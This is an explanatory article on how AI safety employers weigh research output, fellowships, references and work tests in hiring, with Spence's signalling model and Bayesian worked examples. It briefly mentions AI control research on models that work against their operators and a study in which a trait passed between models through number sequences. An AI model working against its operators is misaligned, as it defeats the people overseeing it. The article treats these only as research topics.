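# Research output as a hiring credential in AI safety

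## Who hires in AI safety, and why would they look at research output?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly after that. People who want research jobs in it often hear that they should show research output, meaning public work that an outsider can inspect, such as a paper, preprint, forum post, code repository or project report. An employer may treat that output as a credential, which is anything on an application that the employer accepts as evidence of ability without testing that ability directly.

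The advice makes sense only if employers can learn something from a finished piece of work that they can't learn from a degree or a statement of interest. Whether it makes sense also depends on who the employers are and how much they lose when they hire the wrong person.

### The employers

Large AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI hire for their own safety teams. Independent research organisations, many of them nonprofits, also hire. METR and Apollo Research, for example, build evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do, or tends to do), and Redwood Research studies AI control, or how to use a model safely even if it works against its operators. Governments hire too, notably the United Kingdom through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the European Union through its AI Office. University groups employ doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to work on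 the same questions.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical work, and the other 500 work on policy, governance, advocacy and similar areas. The largest technical employers on its list are UK AISI with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. Roughly three quarters of the technical organisations have ten staff or fewer.

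These headcounts are the author's informed guesses for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Several readers thought the company figures were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team above 40. Another noted that the author had consistently revised the figures for past years upward, and inferred that the current total might be short by 50% to 100%. The author attributed part of the increase to a change of method, so the shortfall may be smaller, but the total is probably still too low.

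Research output matters more for some jobs at these employers than for others. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, a nonprofit that trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees distinguished two kinds of roles at the big AI companies: research roles, in which people try out new approaches to safety, and implementation roles, in which engineers put those approaches into commercial models without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill implementation roles largely with engineers they already employ, who know the codebase, so an outsider with a good paper is mostly competing for research roles. For governance jobs, the interviewees said the main gap was experience inside government, though MATS held fewer interviews on governance.

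### The route in

People usually enter research posts through a fellowship, which is a paid, mentored research programme that lasts a few months and normally ends in a public output. The mentor, an established researcher, supervises the fellow and often chooses or shapes the project. MATS runs the fellowship with the most published data. Its summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors over a ten-week research phase, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, and the autumn cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London.

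Other programmes follow a similar pattern. Pivotal offered nine weeks in London from February to April 2026, with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and mentoring from people at organisations such as Google DeepMind, UK AISI and Redwood Research. Anthropic also runs a fellowship, whose fellows have produced research such as a study of what they called subliminal learning. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model acquired the preference, but only when both models came from the same base model. SPAR is remote and allows part-time work. It pays no stipend, so it can take many more people, about 300 in a single round.

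Applicants often need research output before they can join a programme that would help them produce it. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd, describes some tangible research output as a practical requirement for getting into MATS. Some people therefore attend more than one programme in sequence. In one tally of alumni, 13 fellows had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and another 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, a further entry-level programme.

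Competition for places is severe. One author estimated in spring 2026 that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete a fellowship during the year, though the data behind the acceptance rates had not yet been published. MATS is less selective. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that MATS made 126 offers to 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. Language models did much of the early cutting by screening and scoring applications. 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone.

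Fellows far outnumber new jobs, which explains much of the pressure to stand out. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year and the number of non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates the field adds about 280 posts a year, not counting replacements for people who leave, or one for every seven to nine fellows. The real number of fellows per new post is probably lower, because some people complete more than one fellowship, others return to a doctorate or an existing job, and the staff headcounts may be too low. But even if the true headcount were double the estimate, there would be about four fellows for each new post.

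Employers nevertheless complain of a shortage of supervisors. According to MATS's interviewees, a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance drops, so an organisation with money to hire still cannot take on many beginners. If it grows too fast, it overwhelms its senior staff. It therefore looks for applicants who can work on their own and contribute from the start. In a team of eight, one struggling newcomer can take up much of the senior researcher's week.

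This account is based on interview impressions, as MATS acknowledges, and it does not fit every employer. Some of the larger organisations could supervise more people but said internal headcount limits held them back. The shortage of supervisors is also not simply a lack of willing people. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor at MATS, about twice as many as the 57 who took part. However, mentoring a fellow for ten weeks is a much lighter commitment than managing an employee, and MATS may have turned applicants away because too few met its standard.

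Marius Hobbhahn applied for safety jobs in 2022 and later founded Apollo Research, where he ran several hiring rounds. He says employers in other industries expect to spend a new hire's first months on training, whereas safety organisations had so many capable applicants that they could choose people who would be useful almost immediately. The large number of applicants and the shortage of supervisors both favour people who have already done similar work.

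### What an employer can learn from a finished project

Hobbhahn argues for public work by comparing two imaginary applicants for a post in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Both have a decent background in machine learning and share the organisation's aims. Candidate A has interesting ideas for projects, while Candidate B has good ideas and a three-month interpretability project with public code.

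B's project most obviously shows ability. An employer can read the code, check whether the experiments support the conclusions, and see how B dealt with an unexpected result. A degree certificate or a list of courses gives much less detail about B's ability.

The employer also learns what skills the candidate already has, as distinct from ability. A gifted physicist who has never trained a neural network may have the ability for the job but almost none of the skill. B has spent three months using the subfield's tools and methods, and so needs less time before doing useful work. It also matters how close the earlier work is to the job. MATS included this in its scoring for the largest research track in 2026. Research skills made up half of an applicant's composite score, and the formula cut that part by 15% if the experience was in an adjacent area and by 40% if it was in a distant one.

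Research output can also show interest in the work. B tried interpretability for three months and then applied to do more of it. A may like the idea of interpretability but dislike the daily debugging, and neither A nor the employer can be sure in advance. Hobbhahn says that several times he was convinced he should pursue some direction in AI safety, started a project, and quickly found that he did not enjoy it or was not good enough at it.

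B also finished the project. Many people can describe a promising experiment, but far fewer get it to run, accept that the first version failed, publish the code and write the report. Hobbhahn takes completion as evidence of productivity and endurance, which are hard to judge in an hour's conversation. Employers with few supervisors have particular reason to look for these traits and for acquired skill, because a new hire who lacks any of these will need a senior colleague's time.

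Hobbhahn thinks B's three-month project makes a huge difference to the employer, even though it is short compared with the roughly five years of education that A and B have in common. The project reduces the employer's uncertainty about B. A might well be the better researcher, but the employer has much less evidence to judge by, and a mistaken hire is expensive. B's advantage therefore depends on the quality of the project. Careless code and an overstated conclusion would also reduce the employer's uncertainty, but they would hurt B's chances.

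The comparison is the reasoning of someone who has hired people, and it includes no data on how such hires turned out. It also assumes the two applicants are otherwise equal, which real applicants never are. B may have had savings, a free summer, or a mentor who picked the question and fixed the analysis, while A may have spent the same three months on excellent work that a company's confidentiality rules keep private. Public work is also only one way to learn these things about a person. The people MATS interviewed put more weight on having worked with someone, or on the opinion of a trusted colleague who had.

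### Spence's signalling model

A research project distinguishes an applicant only if a weaker applicant could not have produced it just as easily. Spence worked out this condition for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), and his argument applies to research projects with little change.

Spence starts from an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, and who may not find out for some time after hiring. The employer can see other characteristics of the applicant. Spence calls the ones the applicant cannot change indices, and the ones the applicant can change by spending time, effort or money signals. Employers can use a signal to tell applicants apart only if able applicants need to spend less to acquire it than others do. If everyone had to spend the same amount, they would all make the same choice.

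Suppose, for illustration, that a publishable project takes an able applicant 3 months and a weaker one 12, because the weaker applicant runs into more dead ends and takes longer to get out of them. Suppose also that either applicant would work 6 months for the better chance of a job that the project brings. (This would be true of someone who would work 30 months for the job and whose chance rises by 20 percentage points.) The able applicant will do the project because it takes less than 6 months, and the weaker applicant won't because it takes more. An employer who sees a finished project can therefore conclude that its author is able, even without understanding the research.

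Economists call this a separating outcome because able and weaker applicants make different choices, which lets the employer tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it. Spence described both outcomes, but the names came later. Which outcome occurs depends on how the value of the better chance compares with the two costs.

| Value of the better chance | Able applicant (cost: 3 months) | Weaker applicant (cost: 12 months) | Outcome |
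|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | No project | No project | Pooling |
| 6 months | Does the project | No project | Separating |
| 15 months | Does the project | Does the project | Pooling |

In the bottom row, the jobs are attractive enough that weaker applicants find even 12 months of work worthwhile, so a project no longer distinguishes the able ones. Applicants still can't safely skip the project, because an employer may assume that anyone without one is weak. Spence shows that such a job requirement can persist indefinitely while conveying no information. An employer can restore the separation by requiring two projects, which would take the able applicant 6 months and the weaker one 24, too long for a gain worth 15 months. But the able applicant then spends twice as long to show the same thing.

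Spence's numerical example shows the waste. Some workers produce 1 unit for the employer, and the rest produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers skip education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive workers acquire *y\** of it if 2 − *y\**/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold for any threshold between 1 and 2. Thresholds of 1.1 and 1.9 therefore both sort workers perfectly, but the higher one costs the more productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55.

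Signals can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equally large, the employer pays each worker the average, 1.5, when there are no signals. With signals, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive workers keep less than 1.5 after the cost of their education. The more productive workers do better from signaling when they are rare. If only one worker in ten is highly productive, the average wage without signals is 1.1, and a highly productive worker who clears an education threshold of 1.2 keeps 1.4. An unusually strong applicant in a large, mixed pool therefore has good reason to want a way to stand out.

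In Spence's model, employers hire people, see how they perform, and revise their beliefs about the signal. An outcome is stable when new hires keep confirming what employers already believe. This feedback is likely to be weak in AI safety, where most employers are tiny and make few hires. Spence also points out that employers get no evidence about the kinds of applicant they never hire, so mistaken beliefs about those people can persist. For example, an organisation that interviews only applicants with projects will not learn how the others would have performed.

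The model shows what can happen, but not how much of it happens in any real market. In a later survey of the subject, Spence listed measuring the size of signalling effects, "if any", as one of several lines of research. The 3 and 12 months above are made up. The actual times for stronger and weaker applicants in AI safety could be much closer together, and cheap help from AI systems may be narrowing the gap.

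### How far a project should move an employer

In the idealized version of the example, a project proves that an applicant is able, since only able applicants have one. Spence notes that random variation in what it takes to complete a project will keep an employer from telling people apart perfectly. In research, a strong applicant with a full-time job and small children may never find three free months, while a weaker one with a patient mentor may finish on time. A project therefore only makes it more likely that an applicant is able. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

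Take 1,000 applicants, again with invented numbers, and suppose that 10% of them, or 100 people, are strong. Of the strong applicants 60% have a finished project, which makes 60 people. Of the remaining 900 only 15% have one, which makes 135. So 195 applicants have a project, and 60 of those are strong:

P(strong, given a project) = 60 / (60 + 135) ≈ 31%

The employer's estimate of the chance that an applicant is strong rises from 10% to about 31% if the applicant has a project. It falls to 5% if the applicant doesn't, because 40 of the 805 applicants without a project are strong.

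A line on a CV that triples the probability that an applicant is strong is very informative. Still, more than two thirds of the applicants with a project are not strong, so hiring on the project alone would be a mistake. An employer who interviews only people with projects cuts the number of applicants to consider by four fifths but rejects 40 of the 100 best. Some employers will accept that loss because they receive so many applications. One organisation in the field received 670 for a single post, and recruiters reportedly spend between thirty seconds and about five minutes on a first reading.

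The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, 60% and 15%. Strong applicants are four times as likely as the others to have a project, so seeing one multiplies the odds that an applicant is strong by four, from 1:9 to 4:9. If 30% of the weaker applicants had projects, the estimate would rise only to 18%. If 60% of them did, the employer would learn nothing from the project and the estimate would stay at 10%, which is the pooling outcome again. Anything that makes projects easier for weaker applicants to finish, such as a more generous fellowship or a better coding assistant, moves the estimate toward 10%.

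The starting share of strong applicants also matters. If an earlier screen has already raised it from 10% to 30%, the same project, with the same ratio of four, raises the estimate to 63%. A mentor reading a shortlist can therefore be more confident in an applicant with that project than a recruiter reading every application can, unless the screen already counted the project, in which case the mentor would be counting the same evidence twice.

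A second project would usually give an employer less new evidence than the first, because the free time or helpful mentor that made one possible probably made the other possible too. The employer would learn more from a second project done under different conditions, such as without the mentor.

### Projects that also teach

In Spence's worked example, education reveals a worker's ability without increasing it. A research project would be a pure signal in the same way if it showed an employer that Hobbhahn's candidate B was able but left B no more capable than three months earlier. B's project is clearly not a pure signal, since part of B's appeal is the head start in interpretability. Hobbhahn also advises applicants to get good at the core skills of the job, and he recommends projects partly because people learn from doing them.

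Spence allows for education that makes people more productive as well as revealing their ability. He notes that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everybody acquires it, and it may stop distinguishing anyone. In the earlier example, the weaker applicant faced a cost of 12 months and a gain of 6. If the skills learned from the project are worth another 8 months to that applicant, the total gain of 14 exceeds the cost, and the weaker applicant does the project too. The employer can then no longer sort applicants by who has a project, but all of them are better prepared for the job.

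The effect of replacing projects with a quicker test depends on how much projects signal ability and how much they teach. If projects were only signals and a one-day test gave the same information, able applicants would save most of the three months they spend on a project, and employers would lose nothing. If projects mainly teach, the test would identify able people who still needed training from senior researchers, who have no time to give it. Because supervisors are scarce, employers in AI safety have reason to value the training even where the signal is weak.

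Research can also benefit people other than the applicant and the employer, an effect that Spence sets aside for education. For example, Anthropic's fellows found that a preference for owls could pass from one model to another through lists of numbers, and this result was useful to other researchers regardless of who later hired the fellows.

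## What do hiring managers say they rely on?

In interviews, surveys and job advertisements, AI safety employers have explained how they judge applicants, but their explanations don't obviously agree. In a 2025 survey of 38 people who run AI safety organisations, respondents urged job seekers to make their work public. Late that year, hiring managers told MATS that they learn less from publications than from having worked with a candidate or from a trusted colleague's endorsement. An applicant with three free months would use them differently depending on which answer they followed.

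These are employers' own accounts of how they hire. None of them has published records showing whom it shortlisted and hired, and what evidence each applicant had. A manager may sincerely consider a colleague's recommendation the most important evidence and still reject most applicants after a minute with their CVs.

### The interviews and surveys

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS and reported them in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They spoke for 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. They promised interviewees anonymity and published only what they took to be the consensus, so readers can't tell how many people held a given view.

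They sorted people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Connectors link theory to experiment and create new agendas. Amplifiers manage people and projects so that others get more done. Safety teams at the big AI companies mostly wanted Iterators, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first. Few wanted another Connector. One reader objected that existing organisations would naturally report little need for Connectors, much as a company would report little need for more chief executives.

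Research output is a much better guide to an Iterator's ability than to a Connector's. According to yams and colleagues, if two postdocs have spent the same time in academia and their work is of equal quality, the one with substantially more papers or GitHub commits (recorded changes to published code) is the better Iterator. They found no such shortcut for Connectors. Most of their interviewees thought that recognising a good Connector would require several experts to talk with the person, usually over weeks.

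The rule about postdocs is too strong. A person's paper count also depends on the size of the lab and how freely it grants co-authorship, and a commit can be a corrected typo or a month's work. But the contrast between the two types is plausible. A person who runs many experiments accumulates results, whereas someone two years into a new theory may have little to show.

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews. John Teichman alone conducted and analysed them and wrote the report. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but MATS found that a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more routine experimental work. If they are right, employers will increasingly want the people whose ability is hardest to judge from a publication list. MATS has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, so there is little basis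 for judging this forecast.

The 2025 interviewees called direct collaboration the dominant hiring signal. They thought it gave far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or publications, and they wanted that evidence because they had too few supervisors to risk a hiring mistake. They trusted references from people with an established reputation in AI safety, whose standards they knew, but learned little from professors' letters because, in their experience, every professor calls their students brilliant.

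MATS benefits from this finding because its fellows leave with a mentor who can vouch for them. It concludes that the finding explains why fellowships matter so much as hiring pipelines, and its report ends with an appeal for donations. MATS also chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and employers who are close to MATS may trust its mentors' opinions more than other employers would. The finding may still be right, but a similar result from someone who doesn't run a fellowship would be more convincing.

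The advice to publish comes from *Survey results* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked the 38 leaders who they planned to hire, how people could prepare and which qualities were hardest to find. The respondents strongly recommended showing projects, writing posts and comments, making videos, and building useful things with AI. They said employers need to know that an applicant can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable. 80,000 Hours reported the results in a newsletter, without the wording of the questions or how many people gave each answer. It also runs a job board, so it has some interest in telling readers that they can improve their chances.

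The respondents had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Their advice to publish therefore covers much more than papers and applies to many jobs outside research.

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, talked with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers said they wanted people with a strong track record who could start work with little help. That record could be years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. BlueDot combined the answers into illustrative profiles of an ideal candidate for each kind of job, and only the profile for a research lead includes publications.

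BlueDot ends the article by recommending its own free 30-hour course, which it says employers see as a strong signal of motivation. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey mentioned BlueDot's courses more than any other programme, which gives this claim some outside support. Several thought a course or fellowship could teach talented people enough about AI to be hired, though not for technical research jobs.

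The most detailed account from a single employer is Hobbhahn's *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023). As an applicant in 2022, Hobbhahn reached the final stage at several organisations but received no offers. He then conducted between 70 and 100 interviews within a year at Apollo Research. He looks above all for good past work very close to the job. He thinks a personal network helps only a little, and that interviews reveal far more than he expected, because hardly anyone can fake being a good machine learning engineer for an hour.

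That conflicts with the view of the people MATS interviewed, who trusted collaboration more than interviews. Hobbhahn's main evidence that hiring is fair is that whenever he found out who had got a job he wanted, that person seemed a better fit. He often knew them already, because the field was so small. His experience fits employers picking the best applicant, but it also fits employers picking good applicants from among people they knew. At Apollo, he could see how the people he hired turned out, but not how the ones he rejected would have done. He is also a former MATS fellow who recommends the programme, so his view of training is not entirely independent of MATS.

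### Why publish, if employers trust colleagues more?

The advice conflicts partly because 80,000 Hours and MATS asked different questions. 80,000 Hours asked how people could prepare for a job, while MATS asked employers what they needed and how they hired. An applicant who hasn't worked with anyone at an organization like METR can still write up a project. Publishing can therefore be the best advice for that applicant, even if employers would rather have a colleague's opinion.

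The rest of the conflict might arise because people have different stages of hiring in mind. Perhaps hiring managers notice and shortlist strangers because of their research output, then use references and interviews to decide who gets the offer.

What employers say about their hiring stages partly supports this. Yong and Joseph, a machine learning researcher and a programme manager at the nonprofit that runs the Astra Fellowship, wrote a guide to AI safety interviews. They tell readers who have reached an interview that they have already passed the biggest CV filters. Staff at Google DeepMind described a similar process in 2026. They read CVs and a short note from each applicant, hold a brief screening interview, invite fairly few people to about four more interviews, and match very few to teams. A paper on the CV can help at the start, but by the end interviewers can also judge applicants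 on hours of interviews.

The early filter can easily go wrong. Hobbhahn originally told applicants that a rejection without an interview meant they clearly weren't ready. A MATS mentor who had screened many CVs replied that the process is very noisy and favours people with legible credentials. The mentor added that he accepts many applicants who look mediocre on paper, and Hobbhahn then softened his claim. If the mentor is right, research output matters at the first stage partly because it is easy to spot, and it helps some applicants who are not the best.

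Research output still matters after the shortlist. Yong and Joseph tell candidates to expect close questions about their own projects, including why they designed an experiment as they did, which results surprised them, and what they would do differently. Hobbhahn also had to present his past work in his research interviews. A candidate who contributed little to an impressive paper could pass the CV screen and then struggle in the interview. Interviewers also use past projects to probe research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them and set priorities without constant guidance. They may ask what would change the candidate's mind about a hypothesis, then watch whether the candidate gives way to a weak objection or resists a good one. MATS's interviewees considered taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. A paper is weak evidence of it if someone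 else chose the question.

Personal connections help candidates before the shortlist as well as after it. In its advertisement *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, METR offered $21,000 to anyone whose referral led to a hire, which suggests that unsolicited applications alone did not bring in everyone it needed. The bonus shows that METR values introductions, but not that it gives the referrer's opinion any weight in the final decision. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide for newcomers, also says that people are more likely to find jobs through other people than on job boards.

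METR describes work tests (tasks that an employer sets and grades) as its main way of judging candidates, so references don't decide the offer everywhere. According to METR's *Careers*, a candidate may face a code screen, one or more take-home tests, interviews and an in-person work trial of about two days. When a stranger does well in these, METR learns much of what it might otherwise learn from a colleague.

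The division between stages best describes applicants without contacts. They need visible work to get their applications read, and then have to do well in interviews or tests. Someone the staff already know may get through both stages with very little public work.

### When the employer makes the first move

Public work can also reach an employer who hasn't advertised a job. Hobbhahn reports that several people and organisations asked him to apply for a position or help with a project, and that they almost always mentioned one of his blog posts. He was doing a doctorate in machine learning during his job search, but his plans in AI safety were unrelated to its subject, so his posts were the work a safety employer had most reason to notice.

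Other cases are less direct. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, a researcher at Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, credits part of his career progress to working in public. He thinks this works especially well because so much of the industry is closed, but he also says people often overestimate the technical ability and output of those who are visible. An employer who approaches someone because of a popular post may be overestimating them in this way.

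Another researcher had no undergraduate degree, published machine learning papers with little mentoring, and then joined OpenAI. He described his case as quite unusual and did not say whether anyone at OpenAI had contacted him because of the papers. Only Hobbhahn's account, then, describes employers who said they got in touch because of a piece of public writing.

People who published for a year and heard from nobody have less reason to write about it, so we can't tell from these stories how often the approach works. It is still believable that publishing helps people get hired. A commenter on *Your goal isn't really to get a job* argues that employers start out pessimistic about applicants and struggle to recognise the excellent ones. If so, a good public record helps both the employer and the author by making possible a match that an ordinary application could not.

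### Papers, forum posts and code

Applicants can publish a paper, write a post on a site such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or release code. Employers can learn different things from each. The comparison below is rough, and individual projects vary widely.

| | Paper or preprint | Forum post | Code repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | Usually months | Hours to weeks | Days for a small tool, years for a major one |
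| Who has checked it | Expert reviewers, if a conference or journal accepted it; perhaps nobody, if it is a preprint | Readers, through votes and comments | Users and other contributors, if it has any |
| Credit to one author | Often unclear when there are many authors | Usually clear, as most posts have few authors | Fairly clear from the record of changes, except for who had the ideas |
| Time to appear | Days for a preprint, months for a reviewed paper | The same day | The same day |
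| Who sees it | Machine learning researchers, including those outside AI safety | The AI safety community, including people who hire | Users, and readers who follow a link |

Almost anyone can publish a post in an afternoon, so by Spence's argument an employer has to read the post to learn anything from it. A recruiter with hundreds of applications may not have time to read posts, but can quickly recognise the name of a leading conference. A peer-reviewed paper should therefore have its biggest advantage over a post in the first screening, and a smaller one when a researcher who knows the subject reads the work.

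Some employers want to read applicants' research. The AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team* advertisement lists high-quality write-ups in any medium as highly desirable, including a blog post, an internal report or "an unusually good thread". The advertisement was for a research job that closed to applications on 30 September 2026. The institute is interested in the reasoning as well as the result. Accepting internal reports helps applicants whose current employers keep their research private.

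Peer review gives a recruiter some assurance that experts have looked at a paper, though reviewers seldom rerun the experiments. Forum comments can arrive within hours from people who know the subject well, as happened with Hobbhahn's claim about CV rejections. But forum checking is patchy, because a dull post may get no comments, and votes reflect how much readers liked a post as well as whether it was right.

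Credit is hardest to assign for papers with many authors. METR deals with this in its *Research Stream Lead* advertisement, where one route to the job is having been a key contributor to several impactful outputs. Someone named in the middle of a long author list may also have done a great deal of work. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, commenting on the 2024 interviews, wrote that its paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without research engineers, and pointed readers to the paper's statement of who did what. Without such a statement, an outside employer has to ask the candidate or a co-author.

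Delay matters more because organisations also publish late. Hobbhahn estimates that their public work is three to six months behind their current work. Suppose an applicant reads a team's newest paper, spends three months extending it, and submits the result to a conference that takes another three or four months to decide. By then the topic is between nine months and a little over a year behind what the team is doing. The work still shows ability, but it gives the applicant less of a head start on the job. A preprint or a post would avoid the months of review.

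Code is the most direct evidence for jobs that consist largely of writing it. METR's *Senior Software Engineer* advertisement offered open-source projects or a portfolio as an alternative way to demonstrate expertise. But the code behind a research project is often untidy, because its author needed it to work only once. The AI Security Institute wants clean, documented and reusable code, so a messy public repository could count against an applicant. A solo project also can't show whether someone can find their way around a large codebase that other people wrote, one of the gaps MATS's interviewees complained about.

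### What research job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements are more specific than interviews about what an employer wants, but they are also meant to attract applicants. Employers have reason to keep the stated requirements modest so that good people don't rule themselves out, and METR tells applicants that it would rather review a larger pool than miss someone promising. An advertisement may therefore understate how strong successful applicants usually are.

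In its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement, as it stood in January 2026, Anthropic looks for significant engineering experience, some experience contributing to empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety research. It lists authorship of research papers only as something that strong candidates may also have. Anthropic says that candidates need no formal certifications or education credentials, but later requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. The two statements may be consistent, since experience can substitute for the degree, but an applicant without a degree would be unwise to rely on the first.

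The AI Security Institute says in its control job advertisement that it welcomes a first-author conference paper or a computer science degree, but that it requires neither and won't accept them in place of the abilities it lists. The essential requirements include a demonstrated ability to run experiments on frontier models and to work autonomously on complex research. The desirable ones include existing relationships with AI control researchers and a fellowship "or equivalent evidence of independent research output", which an applicant without such contacts could provide through a good project.

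Other teams at the AI Security Institute have set different conditions. In May 2026, the institute wanted applicants to its model transparency team to have a record of relevant work, and it accepted technical publications, blog posts or other public contributions. *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for its alignment red team, required at least one completed, substantial research project. In *Sub Team Lead*, the institute asked for someone with a record of peer-reviewed publications at top machine learning venues to lead a control sub-team. The stricter wording may reflect the job's seniority.

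Google DeepMind's safety team lists commitment to its mission, initiative and teamwork among the qualities it looks for, but not publications. It tells applicants that some of its jobs depend more on engineering skill than on research experience. The team finds commitment especially hard to judge from a CV, so it wants applicants without relevant job experience to explain in a short note why they want to move into the field. Previous safety research could provide some of the same evidence, but writing a note takes much less work.

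METR's wording has varied with the job. An older METR advertisement for researchers asked for either a strong machine learning publication record or several years of experience with hard engineering or research problems. The requirements in *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from March 2026, include the ability to write great papers and to notice subtle flaws in a method. METR judges these mainly through work tests, so a candidate could in principle demonstrate both without publishing anything. For the stream lead post, METR accepted public research, writing, code or another artefact that showed careful thinking about its research questions.

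Smaller research organisations also leave room for people without papers. Redwood Research lists interest in AI safety, communication skills and technical experience as its general criteria, and does not mention publications. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, has advertised that it is open to people with no existing research record. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, told applicants in *Research Lead* (2026) that publications are "useful but aren't the measure". It was explaining that it judges a research agenda by whether AI companies and governments change what they do, so the remark does not necessarily mean that papers count for little in an application.

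Most of these employers want proof that a person has done research, but few insist on a paper. This helps people who already work as researchers most, since their current job and colleagues can supply the proof. Someone trying to enter the field from outside has fewer alternatives. The lack of a paper requirement may make little practical difference to them, because without some public project the employer has nothing to look at.

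### Engineering and policy jobs

For engineering jobs, employers put professional experience first. In an advertisement for an infrastructure engineer, METR (2026) required at least eight years of work with cloud systems, treated familiarity with AI safety as a bonus, and did not mention publications. For the team that runs its evaluations, METR emphasised carrying out research and building reliable software over research science. The managers who spoke to BlueDot wanted engineers who had shipped high-quality code in demanding settings and could help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. These employers don't seem to mind that an engineer with five years of that experience at a company may have no public work.

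Google DeepMind also changed what its engineering interviews measure. It lets candidates use AI coding agents in all of them and expects most who choose not to will fail. It says it mostly cares how productive a candidate will be with such tools. The team would learn little about that from an old repository of carefully hand-written code.

Policy employers care more about knowledge of government. MATS's interviewees met technically strong candidates who did not know which agencies exist or how regulators make rules, and they thought people learn much of this only by working in government. They also wanted people who could build relationships with opponents and accept partial victories. The 80,000 Hours respondents thought one to three years of policy experience would be plenty. They counted reading, building relationships and contributing to public consultations toward this, so a newcomer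 could start on some of it without a government job.

Writing still matters in policy, but much of it never becomes public. The managers BlueDot consulted looked for people who had turned complex technical research into clear memos and briefings, and who could get those documents to the right officials. A published analysis can show that someone writes clearly, but not that they have access to officials.

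The case for publishing is weaker still for people outside both research and policy. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, a freelancer describes repeatedly being advised to write in public to show commitment and clear thinking, but doubts that this is a good use of most people's time or skills. The freelancer makes an exception for people who want to work in communications, where an employer can judge the writing as a work sample.

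## What does a fellowship project add to an application?

People without contacts in the field often get both their first visible work and their first contact from a fellowship. A completed fellowship shows an employer that a selective programme admitted the applicant, that they have a public output, and that an established researcher has watched them work. Applicants usually put all of this on one line of a CV, but some of this evidence can be strong while the rest is weak. For example, a fellow whose experiment failed may have impressed the mentor, and a fellow with a well-received paper may have left the hard parts to a co-author.

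The evidence also arrives at different times. A fellow can mention the programme as soon as it accepts them. The mentor needs a few weeks to form an opinion, and a paper may not come out until months after the programme ends.

### Admission

An employer can treat admission to a fellowship as the result of tests that someone else has already run, and few employers could test every applicant as thoroughly. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applications from the Berkeley research centre Constellation, lists a coding test, a reference check, work tests and an interview. Pivotal, which accepts about 3% of applicants, gives shortlisted candidates a short video interview, a work task specific to the mentor they want, and a personal interview.

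A low acceptance rate mostly shows that many people applied for few places, not that the programme chose well. Pivotal tells applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor can count for more than their overall background, so someone it turned down may have been just as able but have picked a mentor with no room. Contacts also help, since Constellation encourages applicants to include a reference from its network.

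What admission to a fellowship shows depends on the programme's requirements. Anthropic requires its fellows to be fluent in Python, available full-time for four months, and entitled to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. It looks for a strong technical background in a field such as computer science, mathematics, physics or cybersecurity. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Anthropic says applicants don't need a doctorate, experience in machine learning or published papers, although it lists research projects and open-source contributions among the things strong candidates may have.

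An Anthropic fellow may have done no research before the programme began. Another employer can infer from their admission that they code well and can discuss research intelligently, but has to look at what they did during the four-month programme for evidence that they can carry out a project.

### Whose paper is it?

Fellows often work on a question that someone else thought of. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with their mentor. In the Astra empirical stream, the host organisation pitches the projects. Participants in LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, spend the first week comparing possible projects. The programme then puts them into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor. MATS says that fellows and mentors develop research directions together, and that fellows become more independent as the programme goes on.

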